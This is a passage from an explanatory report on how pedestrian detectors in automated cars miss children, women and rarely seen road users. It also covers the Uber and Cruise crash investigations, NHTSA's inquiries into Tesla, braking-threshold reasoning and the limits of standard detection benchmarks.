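At night the detectors missed 47.17% of light-skinned people and 44.01% of dark-skinned people, a difference of 3.16 points that is not statistically significant. The percentages imply that the night images contained only 119 people labelled as dark-skinned, so a real gap of several points in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

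Despite the revision, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) still describes the study as finding that detectors miss dark-skinned people more often. It also cites separate research in which detectors were right more often about light-skinned people, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a finding of 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Skin tone may therefore matter for some detectors in poor light, but the 7.5-point figure is no longer evidence of this.

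The results for women are more consistent. During the day, the detectors missed 17.2% of men and 17.3% of women, but at night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, a statistically significant gap of 3.37 points. Women's shorter average height and differences in clothing may explain part of the gap.

### Size or appearance?

A child's box is smaller than an adult's at the same distance, and detectors miss small boxes more often. Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to this. They show that both children and the people the detectors missed tend to have small boxes. But this doesn't rule out that detectors also have trouble with the way children look.

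To separate the two causes, we have to compare children and adults whose boxes are the same size. Suppose a detector misses 30% of adults with small boxes and 10% of adults with large ones (all numbers in this example are invented). If 40% of adults have small boxes, it misses 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18% of all adults. If 80% of children have small boxes and the detector missed them at the same rates as adults with boxes of the same size, it would miss 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% of children. If it actually misses 38% of children, size accounts for 8 points of the 20-point gap between children and adults, and something else accounts for the other 12.

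Neither study did this calculation, although both left out the smallest and most hidden people. Li and colleagues labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, yet Faster R-CNN still missed children five times as often as adults. In the EuroCity study, the same type of detector had only about twice the miss rate on pedestrians 30 to 60 pixels tall as on those above 40 pixels. This weakly suggests that size does not fully explain why children are missed more often, since the EuroCity study used different images and calculated miss rates differently.

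Children differ from adults in behavior and proportions as well as size. Brandão notes that they run, play and bend down to pick things up. A young child's head is larger relative to the body than an adult's, and when a child holds an adult's hand, a single box may enclose both.

Some evidence suggests that training data also matter. Six of the methods that Brandão tested had learned from the same two image collections, and their miss rate was 10 percentage points higher for children than for adults. For two methods trained on different data, the miss rate was 8 points lower for children than for adults. If size were the only cause, the choice of training images should make less difference. But with only two methods and 41 children, the reversal could also be due to chance.

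### What this says about commercial cars

The detectors in these studies are public research programs that process one image at a time. A robotaxi's software is trained on far more data, combines several sensors, and gets many frames of each child as the car approaches. Brandão warns that real cars will probably show a different bias for these reasons. The 44% and 26% miss rates for children are therefore not estimates of how often a robotaxi misses them.

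More data solves only part of the problem. If a company labels 100 million people and 3% are children, it has three million examples of children, which is plenty. But children are still only 3% of the people over whom the loss is averaged. The rarest cases also remain rare. If one in 100,000 of those children is lying in the road, the company has only 30 examples.

More frames may not help either, for the same reason they may not help with a stop sign behind leaves. If a detector misses a crouching child because it was trained on very few examples of crouching children, it may miss the child in every frame until the child stands up.

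Despite its large fleet, Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had too few encounters with children to estimate the risk, according to internal documents that The Intercept reported on in November 2023. A safety assessment had warned that Cruise's cars might not take extra care around children. After one simulation, employees could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit a child. In a separate test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with its side mirror. A better detector alone would not have prevented that collision, because the car failed to act properly on what it had detected. Cruise told The Intercept that its cars had not collided with a child on the road. General Motors has since stopped funding the robotaxi business.

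No robotaxi company appears to publish its miss rate for children.

### Prams, scooters and wheelchairs

Many standard tests can't reveal a weakness on children because they don't count children separately. nuScenes, a public collection of camera and lidar data released in 2020, labels adults, children, construction workers and police officers as different classes, but its standard test merges them into "pedestrian". Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* that adults dominate the merged class, so a detector can score well on pedestrians while doing badly on children. Two other widely used collections, KITTI and Waymo's, label only three common classes.

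The "long tail" in the paper's title refers to the many classes that each appear rarely. In nuScenes, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest. When Peri and colleagues retrained standard lidar detectors on all 18 classes, they got an average precision of 0.1 out of 100 on both children and strollers.

Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) continued this work in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* and have since added detectors published as recently as 2026. The table gives average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, for objects within 30 metres of the car. CenterPoint uses only lidar, and the other two also use cameras.

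| Class | CenterPoint (2021) | CCF (2026) | Ma and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.4 | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| Child | 1.2 | 8.1 | 37.0 |
| Stroller | 4.3 | 8.1 | 42.0 |
| Personal mobility | 0.5 | 6.1 | 48.9 |
| Police officer | 0.3 | 10.1 | 18.7 |

These scores differ from miss rates because the test counts a child as not found if the detector puts a box around the child but labels it "adult". Ma and colleagues found that detectors most often confused rare classes with the most common related class, so many of these children probably had a box with the wrong label. A more lenient version of the score does not show how many, because it forgives the opposite mistake, labelling an adult as a child. Under this version, their method's score for children at all distances rises from 32.1 to 44.7, still about half its score for adults.

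A car that detects a child but labels them as an adult should still brake if the child is in its path. But it may wrongly predict that the child will wait at the kerb as an adult would. Similarly, it may detect a police officer directing traffic but not recognise them as someone whose signals it has to obey.

Recognition is worst at a distance. Beyond 30 metres, the best method in the table scored 63.9 on adults but 1.5 on children, and 0 on police officers and people using personal mobility devices. A car at 30 mph needs about 30 metres to stop with ordinary braking. It would therefore already need to be braking by the time this method could recognise a child as a child.

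Strollers are a separate class from the people pushing them, so a detector may find the parent and miss the stroller. A parent crossing from behind a parked van pushes the stroller out first, so it can be in the car's path while the parent is still hidden.

Wheelchair users have no separate class among the 18, and "personal mobility" should not be taken as a measure of how well detectors find them. A wheelchair hides or replaces the outline of the legs, and its user sits at about the height of a child. Both probably lower a detector's score, but these tests can't measure by how much.

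The same goes for people lying in the road, whose shape makes them particularly hard to detect. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult lying across the road 20 metres away is about 87 pixels wide and 20 tall, while a standing adult at that distance is 29 wide and 87 tall. If a detector centred a box for a standing adult on the person lying down, the overlap would be 0.16, far below the 0.5 that tests usually require. The network therefore has to propose a wide, low box and label it "pedestrian", although nearly every pedestrian in its training images was tall and narrow.

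Costumes cause a different problem. Someone in an inflatable dinosaur suit is upright but has no visible face, arms or normal human outline. Lidar should still detect a solid object of roughly human size, even if the camera system doesn't recognize a person. Relying on the camera alone is risky on Halloween, when many of the people in costume are children out after dark.

### Changing the training

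The simplest remedy is to give rare groups more weight. In the earlier example, multiplying the loss on each child by 13 would give children and adults roughly equal influence. Showing the network each image of a child 13 times has a similar effect. Neither method adds new examples of children, and repetition makes a rare class seem more common than it is, so the detector reports it too often.

Peri and colleagues tried to correct for this by turning off the repetition for the last quarter of training. With CenterPoint, average precision rose from 4.3 to 7.4 on the rarest classes but fell from 77.1 to 73.8 on the most common. With another lidar detector, both scores fell. Ma and colleagues report that pasting copies of rare objects into other scenes has also done little for the rarest classes, although it helped with moderately rare ones such as bicycles.

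A second approach is to use what the network learns from common classes to help it detect rare ones. The network learns to label each child as a "child", a "pedestrian" and an "object", so that what it learns from thousands of adults also helps it detect children. On its own, this raised the score for the rarest classes by less than one point.

Adding a separately trained camera detector and more varied training images helped much more. Ma and colleagues combined the camera detector's results with those of CenterPoint, which uses lidar. When the two detectors gave an object different classes, the researchers kept the lidar's position and the camera's label. This raised the score on the rarest classes from 4.3 to 16.9, and training the camera detector on additional images raised it to 23.5. Making the two detectors' confidence scores comparable and then combining them statistically raised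 it to 29.2.

Camera images are cheaper to label than lidar data because people only have to draw flat boxes, so developers can collect many more examples of rare objects. Most of the remaining room for improvement also seems to be in the camera detector. When Ma and colleagues replaced its boxes with perfect ones drawn by people, the score on the rarest classes jumped to 73.6.

Detectors trained on images together with text might help further, because captions mention many things that driving data rarely includes. In principle, a developer could ask such a detector to look for "a person in a wheelchair" without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. The measured gain is modest so far. Grounding DINO, one such detector, had a combined score of 26.0 on the rarest classes, compared with about 23 for DINO, a similar detector trained without text. But Co-DINO, which also uses no text,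 had the highest score, 29.2.

These gains come with slower detection. The best combination took 360 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, even with both detectors running at once. A car travelling at 30 mph covers almost 5 metres in that time. Ma and colleagues say such methods would need further engineering before a car could use them in real time.

Developers can also search their fleet's recordings for rare cases, as Tesla did for stop signs behind foliage. To find missed children, they could search for moments when lidar registered a moving object about a metre tall on the road and the camera detector reported nothing. This doesn't rely on the camera detector's output alone, but it still can't find a child whom both sensors missed.

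Synthetic images can show situations that nobody would stage with real children, such as a toddler lying in the road at night. Li and colleagues suggest generating images of under-represented people in varied light, but they did not test the idea. The network might learn to recognise the look of computer-generated children and do no better on real ones. To find out whether the synthetic images helped, developers must test the network on real images of children that they kept out of training. The largest of these studies had just 591 children to test on.

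## From detection to braking: tracking, combined sensors and the decision to act

A car's software uses many frames, and often several sensors, to decide whether to brake, so missing an object in one frame seldom matters. A miss is dangerous when its cause also affects the next frame or the other sensors.

### Misses that last

As with stop signs, if misses were independent, a detector that misses pedestrians in 10% of frames would miss the same person in ten consecutive frames only once in 10 billion sets of ten. At 30 frames a second, ten frames take a third of a second.

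Now suppose that 1 pedestrian in 100 is crouching in a way the detector never learned to recognise. It misses that person in every frame and misses each of the other 99 at random in 9.1% of frames. The miss rate per frame is still 10%, because 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 9.1% = 10%. But the detector now misses about 1 pedestrian in 100 for ten frames in a row, which is 100 million times as often as before. Waiting for another ten frames doesn't help it detect the crouching pedestrian. A test that scores each frame separately would give both detectors the same result.

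False alarms can also be random or lasting. To filter out the random ones, a tracker can wait for several detections before it treats an object as real. If it requires three detections in five frames, a person whom the detector finds in 90% of frames passes 99.1% of the time, while a stray box with a 5% chance of appearing in each frame passes only 0.12% of the time. But a poster of a pedestrian may pass every time, because the detector responds to it in every frame. Requiring three detections also delays the response by at least two frames after the first detection, during which a car at 45 mph travels 1.3 metres.

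Once the software is tracking a person, it can make up for a few missed frames by predicting where the person should be. This works only if it links each new detection to the earlier ones. In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the software repeatedly failed to do this.

### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a street, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

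The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The table shows how the software classified her and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
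| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed the woman's class, it discarded her earlier positions. It then had no record of her movement and usually treated her as stationary. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted her path from the typical goal of that class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to travel along the lane, but she was walking across it.

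Her positions alone would have shown this. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres sideways in half a second, which lidar can easily measure. The software can calculate an object's path without identifying it.

A correct label might not have been enough either. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from someone's movement, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman as one. Uber should have anticipated this, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks.

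The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph, but held off emergency braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It calculated that hard braking could not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a video, had been looking down until about a second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

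Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much by itself, because Uber also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software detected the emergency. A rough calculation that ignores brake lag suggests that, without the delay, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second. With that limit and the same maximum braking of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

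Earlier, the car had a much better chance to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, it was 74 metres from the collision point, and ordinary braking of 3 m/s² would have stopped it in about 67 metres.

The Volvo's emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving. Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's driving system, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system began braking only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its path. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the British vehicle-testing organisation Thatcham Research also recreated the crash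 on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, to account for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

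The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, and that Uber's inadequate safety practices contributed. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

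The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian, but misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used Exponent's data to show that tracking was less reliable than this suggests. The car stopped tracking the woman continuously two seconds before it hit her, and afterwards classified her only intermittently. It eventually braked because something occupied the space ahead. If it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, it would not have hit her.

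Earlier, 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, it had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding. But its software did not account for possible collisions between other road users.

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the woman then fell out of the lidar's view, but a camera on the left side still showed her feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. As the car pulled over, a front wheel slipped because she was trapped underneath. The software detected a problem with the car's movement and stopped the car, without recognising that a person was under it.

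Trackers normally delete an object after a period without detections. That makes sense for a car that has turned a corner, but a pedestrian who disappears a metre from the bumper may be under the vehicle. It is safer for the vehicle to stay still until a person has checked. Cruise had remote staff who could have checked, but the car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped and was already pulling over by the time they connected.

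Cruise was unlikely to discover this weakness through road driving alone. Its investigation report to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024) describes the crash as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles.

### When two sensors share a miss

Uber's and Cruise's cars both had lidar as well as cameras. A second sensor can greatly reduce misses, but only if it detects the people the first one misses.

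Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both systems miss 1% × 1% of pedestrians, or 1 in 10,000. But if the lidar misses a tenth of the people the camera misses, both miss 1% × 10% of pedestrians, or 1 in 1,000. That is ten times as many, even though each sensor still misses only 1%. If engineers improved the lidar until it detected everyone the camera found, the car would still miss 1 in 1,000.

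Both sensors can miss the same object for ordinary reasons. A parked van can block the view of both, and thick fog weakens both. Their detectors may also have learned from recordings of the same streets, which show too few crouching children. The separate miss rates don't show how often both sensors fail together, so those cases have to be counted directly.

The car also needs a rule for when only one sensor reports a person. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports a person, it misses only the people both sensors miss, but it reacts to false alarms from both. If it brakes only when both report a person, it has far fewer false alarms but misses anyone whom either sensor misses. In the example with shared misses, this second rule would miss 1% + 1% − 0.1%, or 1.9%, of pedestrians, so adding lidar would nearly double the 1% miss rate of the camera alone.

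A better method is to weight each sensor's evidence by how reliable that sensor is in the current conditions. For example, the software could give more weight to lidar at night, and it would rely on the camera to read a traffic light.

### The case for cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its driver assistance system in mid-2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that year that the software has to choose between radar and camera readings when they conflict, and that cameras are much more precise. Removing radar avoids these conflicts and radar's false alarms.

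Another argument for cameras is that people drive mainly by sight, and engineers design roads for human drivers. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to millions of cars, which can then send back recordings of rare situations.

Human drivers show that good driving is possible without lidar or radar, but current cameras and software may not match human eyes and judgement. People also crash in fog and glare, so an automated car that saw only as well as people do would share some of their failures.

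The main argument for adding lidar or radar is that they fail for different reasons than cameras do. For example, radar still works in fog that hides a vehicle from the cameras. But radar is poor at detecting pedestrians, fog can also weaken lidar, and both sensors add cost.

A second sensor can also reveal that the first one isn't working. If radar detects a vehicle 40 metres ahead and the camera system detects nothing, the mismatch indicates a fault and the car can slow down. A car with only cameras has to detect missing objects from the images themselves, which is difficult because a vehicle hidden by white haze can look much the same as an empty road in haze.

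### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility focuses on how well what the agency calls the degradation detection system works. This system is meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA began its preliminary investigation because of four crashes and has since identified nine. The fatal one killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Just Auto reports that the agency is examining whether six more crashes are related. The number of cars covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million when the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis.

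NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed so far, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The system thus missed the vehicle and also did not warn the driver in time that it might be missing things.

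Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA closed the preliminary investigation in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

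In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also described a more ambitious remedy, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Presumably, the network uses raw pixel readings instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail in very bright and very dark areas. It could not restore detail in a pixel that had already reached its maximum value, or show an object if fog had scattered the object's light before it reached the camera.

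The nine crashes show that drivers could not count on a timely warning, which a system that requires human supervision depends on. A count of nine among 3.2 million cars can't establish whether FSD is more dangerous in poor visibility than human drivers or cars with lidar, because that would require knowing how far each group drove in such conditions. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the count may be too low.

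On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much more data in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), including the distance driven each month in each driving mode and the maximum distance at which the system detects objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A driver looking away could easily miss a silent alert.

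In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. The document does not appear to be public, and its conclusions can't be established from the title alone. NHTSA also asks whether several public statements are accurate, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

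### When to brake

Whichever sensors it uses, a car is often unsure whether there is a person ahead. Let *p* be the probability that someone is in its path, *F* the cost of braking for nothing (a false alarm), and *M* the cost of failing to brake for a real person (a miss). If braking prevents the collision, the expected costs are:

- braking: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- not braking: *p* × *M*

Braking is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. Rearranging gives:

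brake if *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If hitting a person is 999 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability of a person exceeds 1 in 1,000. A threshold of 50% would be right only if the two errors were equally bad. A detector that discards every box scoring below 0.5 may therefore remove people for whom the car should brake, before their boxes reach the planning software.

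The threshold depends on the situation. If a lorry following closely makes a false alarm ten times as harmful, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%. A false alarm does much less harm if the car only slows gently, so gentle slowing is worthwhile at a lower probability. It also gives the car more time to collect evidence. Uber's car could have slowed gently while its software kept reclassifying the woman, which would have reduced the need for emergency braking.

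Waiting for more evidence also leaves less distance for braking, which the formula doesn't include. During Uber's one-second delay, the car travelled about 19 of the last 22 metres.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule requires a probability, but a detector's confidence score may not be one. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right, so that 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 contain a real object. Suppose the car brakes when the score is above 0.001. If boxes that score 0.05 actually contain a person only once in 10,000 cases, the car will brake for all of them unnecessarily. If boxes that score 0.0005 in glare contain a person once in 100 cases, the car will not brake for any of them, even though it should.

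Calibration is hard to check at such low probabilities. If 10,000 boxes each have a 0.1% chance of containing a person, about 10 should contain one, but chance alone could easily make the number anything from 4 to 17. Developers would need to repeat the check in different conditions, because scores that are accurate on a clear day may not be in fog.

Shared errors can also distort the probability. Suppose the odds that someone is crossing ahead are 1 to 20 before any sensor readings are considered. The camera and the lidar both detect nobody, and each result is ten times as likely when nobody is there as when someone is. If the software treats the results as independent, the odds fall to 1 to 2,000, or about 0.05%. That is below the 0.1% threshold, so the car drives on. But if the same fog is blocking both sensors, the second result may add no information. The odds are then 1 to 200, or about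 0.5%, which is above the threshold.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help if the detector proposes no box. If the network never learned to recognise a crouching child, for example, the software may have no score to compare with the threshold.

### Unexpected braking in Teslas

A low threshold can also make a car brake very often. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the car may brake needlessly up to 999 times for every time it brakes for a real person. The formula allows this because it treats every decision separately, but each false alarm can do more harm when false alarms are frequent. After dozens of them, a driver may switch the system off, or press the accelerator when the car brakes for a real pedestrian.

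Tesla owners have complained about this problem, known as phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes the agency's investigation, opened in February 2022, into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 3.4 m/s², slightly harder than ordinary braking for a stop sign. Many complaints mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road.

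NHTSA and Tesla had received reports on 25,900 different cars, or 3.7% of those under investigation. Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This weakens the argument that removing radar reduces false alarms, at least for the first versions of the software. But Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 to address the braking, and complaints later declined without a return to radar. There were 45 reported incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity may explain part of the earlier peak, since complaints rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and press reports.

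The agency closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. It had identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard to drivers to be low, although it said it was not ruling out a defect. The result suggests that moderate false braking on a highway is less dangerous than it feels, which would justify a fairly low threshold for braking. However, drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and a driverless car has nobody to do that.

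The decline in complaints doesn't show whether Tesla's cars also became better at detecting real hazards. Tesla could have reduced false braking by improving the detector, or by requiring more certainty before the car brakes, which would cause more misses. In its letter of 2 July, three days after closing the braking investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla about updates since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility. For each update, it requested the number of false alarms and misses, and any trade-off Tesla had observed between them.

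## How missed detections are measured

Because a detector's miss rate depends on its confidence threshold, researchers usually combine the results at many thresholds into one score. The two most common scores are average precision and the log-average miss rate.

### The two standard scores

To calculate average precision, testers sort all of a detector's boxes by confidence, highest first, and work down the list. At each correct box, they record the precision, which is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct. They add up these values and divide by the number of real objects, so an object the detector never finds adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the division. Many tests smooth the precision values first, which changes the result slightly.

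Suppose a set of images shows five pedestrians in total. Detector A's first, second and fourth boxes are hits, and it never finds the other two people. The precision at its hits is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so its average precision is 2.75 ÷ 5, or 0.55. Detector B finds all five people, with its 1st, 4th, 6th, 8th and 20th boxes. The precision at those hits is 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which also adds up to 2.75, so its average precision is also 0.55. But A misses at least two people at every threshold, while B can find everyone if 15 false alarms are acceptable.

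Pedestrian researchers more often use the log-average miss rate. They set nine levels of false alarms per image, from 0.01 to 1, each about 1.8 times the one before. For each level, they lower the confidence threshold as far as they can without exceeding that many false alarms, and record the miss rate *m*. The score is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates:

log-average miss rate = (*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*₉)^(1/9) = exp[(ln *m*₁ + ln *m*₂ + … + ln *m*₉) ÷ 9]

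Here is an example with invented miss rates:

| False alarms per image | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 32% | 26% | 20% | 16% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The geometric mean of the nine miss rates is 12.5%, while their ordinary average is 15%. A geometric mean depends on ratios, so halving any one of the nine rates lowers it to 11.6%. With 1,000 pedestrians, halving the first miss rate means finding 160 more people and halving the last means finding 25 more, but both changes lower the geometric mean by the same amount.

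A car also runs at one threshold, not nine. At 30 frames a second, 0.01 false alarms per image means 18 a minute from a single camera, and 1 per image means 30 a second. A detector can score well because it performs well at false-alarm rates that a particular car would never use.

*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) extended the range down to 0.0001 false alarms per image, or about one every five and a half minutes of video. On Caltech, a collection of street video from Los Angeles, the average miss rate of the best detector of 2015 rose from 18.5% to 33.2%, because the wider range included thresholds at which the same detector missed many more people.

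### People the tests leave out

Most published scores cover only some of the pedestrians in the images. Khan, Nawaz and Dengel (2023), in *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving*, list the usual limits for Caltech and CityPersons:

| Subset | Share of the body visible | Height in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | At least 65% | At least 50 pixels |
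| Small | At least 65% | 50 to 75 pixels |
| Heavy occlusion | 20% to 65% | At least 50 pixels |
| All | At least 20% | At least 20 pixels |

The main score comes from the "reasonable" subset. A pedestrian outside a subset's limits counts as neither a hit nor a miss, and even "all" leaves out anyone who is less than 20% visible or under 20 pixels tall. Someone 40 pixels tall and half hidden is included only in "all", which papers report less often. The subset definitions are not fully standard, since Feifel and colleagues define heavy occlusion on CityPersons without the 20% visibility minimum.

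The height limit excludes children at shorter distances than adults. Feifel and colleagues calculate that an adult 22 metres away is about 190 pixels tall in CityPersons images. By proportion, an adult falls below 50 pixels at about 84 metres, and a child 1.10 metres tall does so at about 54 metres. A car travelling at 35 mph needs slightly more than that, 56 metres, to respond and stop, so the headline score excludes the child at the distance where the car should first detect them.

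The visibility limit matters more close to the car. The "reasonable" subset excludes a person 10 metres ahead who is 60% hidden by a parked car. Feifel and colleagues show a CityPersons image in which the subset omits a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

The miss rate for a subset counts every person equally, regardless of their distance from the car. The CityPersons validation images contain 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres and 1,269 farther away. If a new version of a detector missed 7% of the distant people instead of 9%, but 4% of the near ones instead of 1%, its total miss rate would fall from 7.3% to 6.4%, even though it would miss about 14 people near the car instead of 3 or 4.

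*Pedestrian Detection based on Visible Guided Occlusion Handling* (Huang, Chiu and Su, 2025) contains an example of this trade-off. During training, the program normally compares the detector's boxes with a person's whole body, but it compares them with only the visible part if the person is hidden enough. Raising the cutoff for this rule from 20% visible to 40% improved the headline score on Caltech from 4.5% to 3.4%, but worsened the score for heavily hidden people from 25.4% to 27.7%. The researchers used the 40% version for their main Caltech results, and a reader who saw only the headline score would think it was better in every way.

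### The best scores and the human baseline

The table shows the lowest log-average miss rates in the 2025 comparison by Huang and colleagues, with the detector that achieved each. VGPD is their own detector.

| Test images | Reasonable | Small | Heavy occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | 7.7% (VGPD) | 8.7% (LSFM) | 27.1% (MTOM) |
| Caltech | 2.0% (MTOM) | 2.5% (F2DNet) | 27.7% (VGPD) |

No detector is best at everything. On CityPersons, MTOM has the lowest miss rate for heavily hidden people, but its miss rate for small people is 15.6%, nearly twice LSFM's.

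Scores for the same detector can differ a lot between sources. Huang and colleagues report that LSFM scores 3.1% on Caltech's "reasonable" subset and 35.8% on heavy occlusion, while *pedestrian detection on caltech*, a community list on OpenCodePapers, gives 0.87% and 19.5%. Extra training data probably explain the difference. The list also has two entries for F2DNet, which scores 20.4% on heavy occlusion with extra training data and 38.7% without it.

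To find out how much detectors could still improve, Zhang and colleagues asked experts in the field to mark pedestrians in Caltech's 4,024 test images. The experts saw the images in random order and without neighboring frames, because most detectors also worked on single images. They drew a line from the top of each person's head to a point between the feet, and a program turned the line into a box. As a check, they marked about a tenth of the images twice, and the two sets of results differed by only one box. When detectors of the time found about 95% of the pedestrians, they made ten times as many errors as the experts.

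In 2020, the survey *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* described results on Caltech's "reasonable" subset as close to saturated. In 2023, Khan and colleagues reported that LSFM had beaten the human baseline on Caltech, which they called a first in pedestrian detection.

This doesn't mean LSFM detects pedestrians better than a human driver. A driver sees movement and can look again, whereas the experts had to judge isolated images of 640 by 480 pixels. The comparison also concerns people who were mostly visible and in daylight. On heavily hidden people, even the better of LSFM's two published scores is 19.5%.

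When scores are this low, mistakes in the labels matter too. Zhang and colleagues found that Caltech's original labels missed some people and marked some things that were not people. Many boxes were also slightly misplaced, because a program had filled in the positions between hand-labeled frames without allowing for people bobbing up and down as they walk. Correcting the test labels alone improved the 2015 detector's score from 18.5% to 15.8%. A half-point difference between two modern detectors on the uncorrected labels could therefore come from label errors.

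### Separating people by where they are

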